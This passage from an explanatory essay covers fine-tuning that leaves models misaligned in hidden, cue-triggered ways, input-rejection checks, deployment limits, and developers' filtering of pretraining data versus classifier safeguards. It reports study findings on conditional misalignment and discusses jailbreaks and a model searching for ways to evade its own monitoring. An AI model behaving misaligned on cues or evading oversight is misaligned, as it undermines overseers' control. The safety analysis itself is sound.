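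These repairs may be less complete than they look. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three remedies: diluting the bad data with good data, fine-tuning on good data afterwards, and changing the prompts used in training. After each one, a model could pass standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contained certain cues, such as features resembling the original training data. Changing the pretraining data does not seem to prevent the problem either. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on three narrow datasets of bad examples, and all four models became misaligned, including those pretrained on filtered data or on stories about well-behaved AI.

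In most of these experiments, every fine-tuning example was bad. A company's own records would normally be mostly good, and the OpenAI team found that the damage depended on the share of incorrect data. In practice, the danger is probably greatest for a company that generates its training data automatically and makes the same mistake throughout.

### Keeping a specialist within its domain

Developers can try to stop a narrowly trained model from acting on unfamiliar inputs. The simplest check rejects any input on which the model's confidence is below a threshold. Hein and colleagues' theorem shows that this can fail because the model may be most confident on the least familiar inputs.

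Rejecting inputs on which a network has low confidence can work badly even with ordinary pictures. One study trained a network on small photographs of ten kinds of object and set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of new photographs of those objects. The network also accepted 78% of pictures of house numbers. The study then trained the network to spread its confidence evenly over all the classes when it saw random noise, including noise altered to be as misleading as possible. After this training, it accepted only 12% of the house numbers and was no less accurate on its own task. But it accepted about 71% of photographs of other kinds of object both before and after, so the method helped least with inputs that resembled the training data.

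Rejecting an input is useful only if something else can handle it. Hein and colleagues suggest that a medical system could pass the case to a doctor and a self-driving car could turn to other sensors. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention research on agents that ask an expert, at a cost, when a situation seems unfamiliar. A stricter threshold catches more mistakes but sends the expert more routine cases.

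Even a good check on inputs might not have caught the failures described above. A CoinRun level with a moved coin looks much like any other level, and the positions that beat KataGo are legal Go. Restricting a fine-tuned coding assistant to questions about code would block most of the bad advice seen in the experiments. But it would let through coding requests that resemble the bad training data, and hidden misalignment can reappear on those prompts.

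Developers can also keep a system in familiar conditions by limiting where people use it. Waymo runs driverless taxis only in selected American cities. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that the company had allowed them on freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three cars had entered an active construction closure, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and corrective steps. After the November order, Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but kept driving on ordinary streets. The state's restriction will last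 until the company shows it has fixed the problem.

The reports do not connect these incidents to Waymo's training data, so they are not evidence for or against narrowing. They do show how deployment limits work. A permit that allows a type of road can't prevent temporary changes such as roadworks, so the cars met difficult conditions inside their approved area. But the regulator could tighten the limit without waiting for anyone to retrain the system, and the rest of the service could continue. This works for a fleet that one company operates under a permit, but the developer of an open-weight model can't similarly withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

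## What AI developers report from practice

The language model filtering experiments described above used models far smaller than the ones companies sell. The companies presumably know more about how filtering works at full scale, but they publish little about it. Several have written that they filter pretraining data for safety, usually in a sentence or two and without comparing the released model to an unfiltered one. These statements come from companies with products to defend, and they deserve less weight than a controlled experiment.

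### What companies disclose

OpenAI wrote in the model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*). It reused its GPT-4o filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. In the quoted passage, OpenAI doesn't say how much text it removed or how the filtering affected the models' abilities.

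Goldman also interviewed Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI and worked on *Deep Ignorance*. Biderman said companies hide the details of pretraining to keep them from competitors and because they worry about copyright claims.

Anthropic is vaguer. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification. Anthropic uses almost the same words for the later Claude Sonnet 5.5. "Classification" could mean filtering out weapons documents, spam, or both.

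Google's descriptions are no more precise. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) quotes the Gemini developers as saying they remove harmful content "based on our policies". For the open-weight Gemma models, Google says it uses simple rules and classifiers to remove "harmful or low-quality content". A reader can't tell from either phrase whether a virology paper counts as harmful.

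Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that those for ten models or model families, including Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, mentioned no strategy for filtering harmful content. Developers used to be more open about filtering than they are in recent reports, which tend to describe it only in general terms. For example, C4, a widely used web dataset, was released in both filtered and unfiltered versions. The survey mainly covers content that harms vulnerable groups, such as hate speech, so it doesn't show how many companies filter out weapons material.

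Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The report runs to more than 150 pages but has only one paragraph on safety filtering. The company removed duplicates, sexual and similar content, and sensitive personal data. It left "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training, so Beam apparently had no filter aimed specifically at biological or chemical weapons.

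Reflection AI rates Beam's risk as "Limited" for both kinds of weapon. The company defines "Limited" as adding no material risk compared with similar open-weight models, so a model can have dangerous knowledge and still get this rating. In the company's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can quickly undo refusal training.

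The same report suggests why a developer might resist broad filtering. Science and technical text made up about 24% of Beam's training tokens, and the model trained on that text about twice on average. Reflection AI found that standard web-quality filters would have discarded 80–88% of the tokens in its web collections on science, code and mathematics, so it built separate filters for each. A company that builds special filters to keep technical text is unlikely to want to remove much of its biology text.

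### Why Anthropic did not rely on filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, gave a fuller explanation in a post on X in early 2026. He began by saying that filtering is attractive because a developer has much less to fear from stolen weights or jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) if the model knows nothing about a dangerous subject.

Anthropic looked into filtering information about chemical and biological weapons out of its training data and decided against it. Removing only information directly about these weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei accepted that more research could have improved those results, but thought success would probably require removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, which would make the models much less useful to scientists. He also expected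 filtering to matter less as models learn to look things up for themselves.

Anthropic relies instead on classifiers, separate models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block dangerous exchanges. Classifiers are easier to correct than a training-data filter. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company aims to strengthen its classifiers against a newly found jailbreak within days to weeks.

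Wei's account seems to conflict with the 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, in which filtering removed a third of a model's advantage over guessing on dangerous questions. Both could be right, because the experiment compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one, while a safeguards team has to show that a model falls below a fixed level of danger. If a model starts far above that level, losing a third of its advantage may not bring it below.

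### Was Claude Opus 4 filtered?

One commenter in an online discussion of Wei's post claimed that Anthropic had already tried this with Claude Opus 4. The commenter said the company filtered weapons material from the training data to keep the model below its threshold for "AI Safety Level 3" protections, but could not show conclusively that it had succeeded. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use such weapons.

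Anthropic's documents confirm that it could not rule out that Opus 4 was above the threshold. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable but judged this result too close to that limit to be reassuring, so it released the model with the stronger protections as a precaution. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards in 2025 for similar reasons.

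The documents do not show whether Anthropic filtered weapons material out of the model's data. The company's table of measures for its deployment standard lists classifiers, monitoring, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and access controls, but not data filtering. A developer might still filter its data without relying on the result. Anthropic's more detailed *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is public only in redacted form.

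Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that filtering failed. An unfiltered Opus 4 might have been well over the threshold, and measuring the filter's effect would require comparing the two models.

### O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Wei's account but argued that people should not change their minds about filtering without more evidence. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple list of banned terms or a multi-stage filter, and how much harmless knowledge the models lost for a given reduction in dangerous abilities. He also asked whether the tests were textbook questions or long practical tasks, and whether the company had run all these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

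O'Brien's most useful question was what replaced the discarded text. In his team's experience, replacing the flagged documents with more general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. If Anthropic didn't do this, Wei may have overestimated how much usefulness a broad filter would sacrifice. But O'Brien gave no figures for the effect, and his team's published tests left out virology and medical genetics, where the damage would probably be greatest.

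Someone else in the discussion estimated that training a model with 6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000. Anthropic could easily afford to publish comparisons at that scale, but those results wouldn't establish what happens in its largest models. O'Brien said that EleutherAI wanted to study how the effects of filtering change with model size but lacked the computing power. Rathi and Radford have since partly answered this question with their work on token filtering, but only for small models.

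O'Brien also argued that companies can debate the tradeoff only because their closed models have other safeguards, which open-weight models lack. Wei's account is therefore fairly good evidence that narrow filters were not enough for one company's closed models, but much weaker evidence about what developers of open-weight models should do.

### When models can look things up

Another participant in the discussion made a more general version of Wei's point about research tools. Even if a filter worked perfectly, the model could still find dangerous information on the web and reason about it, much as the filtered models in the open-book test used the abstracts they were given. The developer would have to train the model not to do this or monitor its searches, and if those safeguards work, the filter seems redundant.

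Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 show how hard it is to separate what a model learned in training from what it can look up. The company gave its models search tools in the biological knowledge tests. In the weapons-planning trial, people could use Claude's research tools as well as the internet. Filtering the training data might have removed a good deal of what the model learned without changing these results much.

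Still, the conclusion follows only if the other safeguards nearly always work. Anthropic acknowledges that outside testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks against its classifiers. If monitoring stops 95 of every 100 attempts, and the missing knowledge makes half of the other five fail, the filter cuts successful attempts from 5 to 2.5. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because someone skilled enough to get past the monitoring is also more likely to know which papers to look for.

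Filtering might also make monitoring easier. A filtered model has to retrieve instructions for growing a virus instead of producing them from what it learned in training, and a classifier can scan the page it retrieves. This would help only if the developer controls the model's access to the web.

O'Brien's reply oversimplifies the case of open-weight models. The filter isn't redundant when no one can monitor the model, but anyone who downloads a copy can also connect it to a search engine unmonitored. Any obstacle the filter poses to amateurs will therefore shrink as open-weight models get better at research.

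Another objection is that a sufficiently capable model could work out the missing knowledge from basic science, since people once did. But people needed years of experiments to do it, and a model can't deduce every result it would need from a textbook. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence on how much a leading model could reconstruct.

Wei conceded that filtering might be worthwhile against other threats, and gave the example of removing papers on AI control, the study of how to restrain and monitor models that may not be trustworthy. Few users need a model to know this literature. A model that had to search for ways to evade its own monitoring would also leave a record of the search, so the argument that models can use tools to find filtered material is much weaker here.

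### One filtered model, two versions

O'Brien proposed a way to avoid the conflict between safety and scientific usefulness. A developer would pretrain one model on filtered data and then make two versions of it. The developer would fine-tune the public version as usual, and it would serve more than 99% of users. Before fine-tuning the other version, the developer would train it on the removed documents and any further dual-use data. Only registered users, such as biologists, could use that version.

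Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each version of a filtered model needs its own training run. O'Brien's plan would partly solve this problem, since the two versions would share the most general stage of training. GRAM, the method with removable modules, is meant to solve the same problem but keeps all the knowledge in one model.

The saving may be smaller than it looks, because both versions still need the later stages of training. Beam's pretraining used 6,144 chips for about 22 days, while its main reinforcement learning run used about 10,500 chips for roughly four weeks, about twice as much chip time. A company that trained this way would have to repeat the reinforcement learning for the second version or find a way to transfer its results.

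If a filtered model learns the missing subject quickly, the developer can produce a second version that knows it with little training, but an attacker can do the same with a downloaded copy of the first. Slower learning makes the filter more protective, but biologists then wait longer for a good model. The developer does have an advantage over most attackers because it already holds all the documents it removed.

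For a closed model, classifiers are a simpler way to give only vetted users access to dangerous knowledge. Anthropic already exempts some vetted organisations from certain blocks, without training a second model. But the public and the vetted users then share a model that contains all the dangerous knowledge, so a successful jailbreak or theft exposes all of it. Branching, which keeps that knowledge in a second version for vetted users, would limit the exposure if the company guards that version closely.

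### Filtering and censorship

A developer who can remove knowledge of virology from a model can also remove facts about a massacre or a banned political party. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that researchers who make AI safer are also building tools for censors. They cite reporting that Chinese companies filter "problematic" information out of their training data and compile lists of sensitive keywords. Censorship can also reach models when developers don't filter the data. Western models give censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the text available in that script.

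Filtering is inconvenient for this purpose. Ball and Hackemann point out that it requires access to the whole pretraining process and a lot of computing power, while a company can change a model's hidden instructions almost instantly and at almost no cost. A government can also ban a model. China's censors already have keyword filters, so abandoning research on safety filters would do little to stop them.

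However, filtering works for censorship for the same reason it works against weapons. Ball and Hackemann describe a view of jailbreaks as a kind of insurance for freedom, since they let people get information that a model has been instructed to withhold. But no jailbreak can extract a fact that the model never learned, and a user who gets a vague answer may not realise that anything is missing. People can paste the missing history into a prompt only if they know it exists and can find it.

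Filters can also unintentionally remove more text about some groups of people than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to web sentences that named identifiable people. One profanity filter removed 0.89% of the sentences naming Western women and 0.21% of those naming Western men. A list of banned words removed 4.2% and 2.3%, respectively. The researchers' conclusion that filtering affects women most holds mainly for filters aimed at offensive language. A filter that kept text resembling popular web pages removed 33.1% of the sentences naming Western women and 44.6% of those naming Western men.

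Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue because they consider it necessary to prevent serious harm. They call for competition between models and for more disclosure, at least to independent auditors. A developer that filters its training data could publish its definition of the removed subject, the share of text it discarded and a sample of the harmless documents it removed by mistake, as O'Brien and colleagues largely did. Outsiders could then check that a biology filter removes only biology, and the information would be of little help to an attacker. Disclosure would also make it harder for a company to pass off political filtering as safety work, though it would not restrain a government that censors openly.
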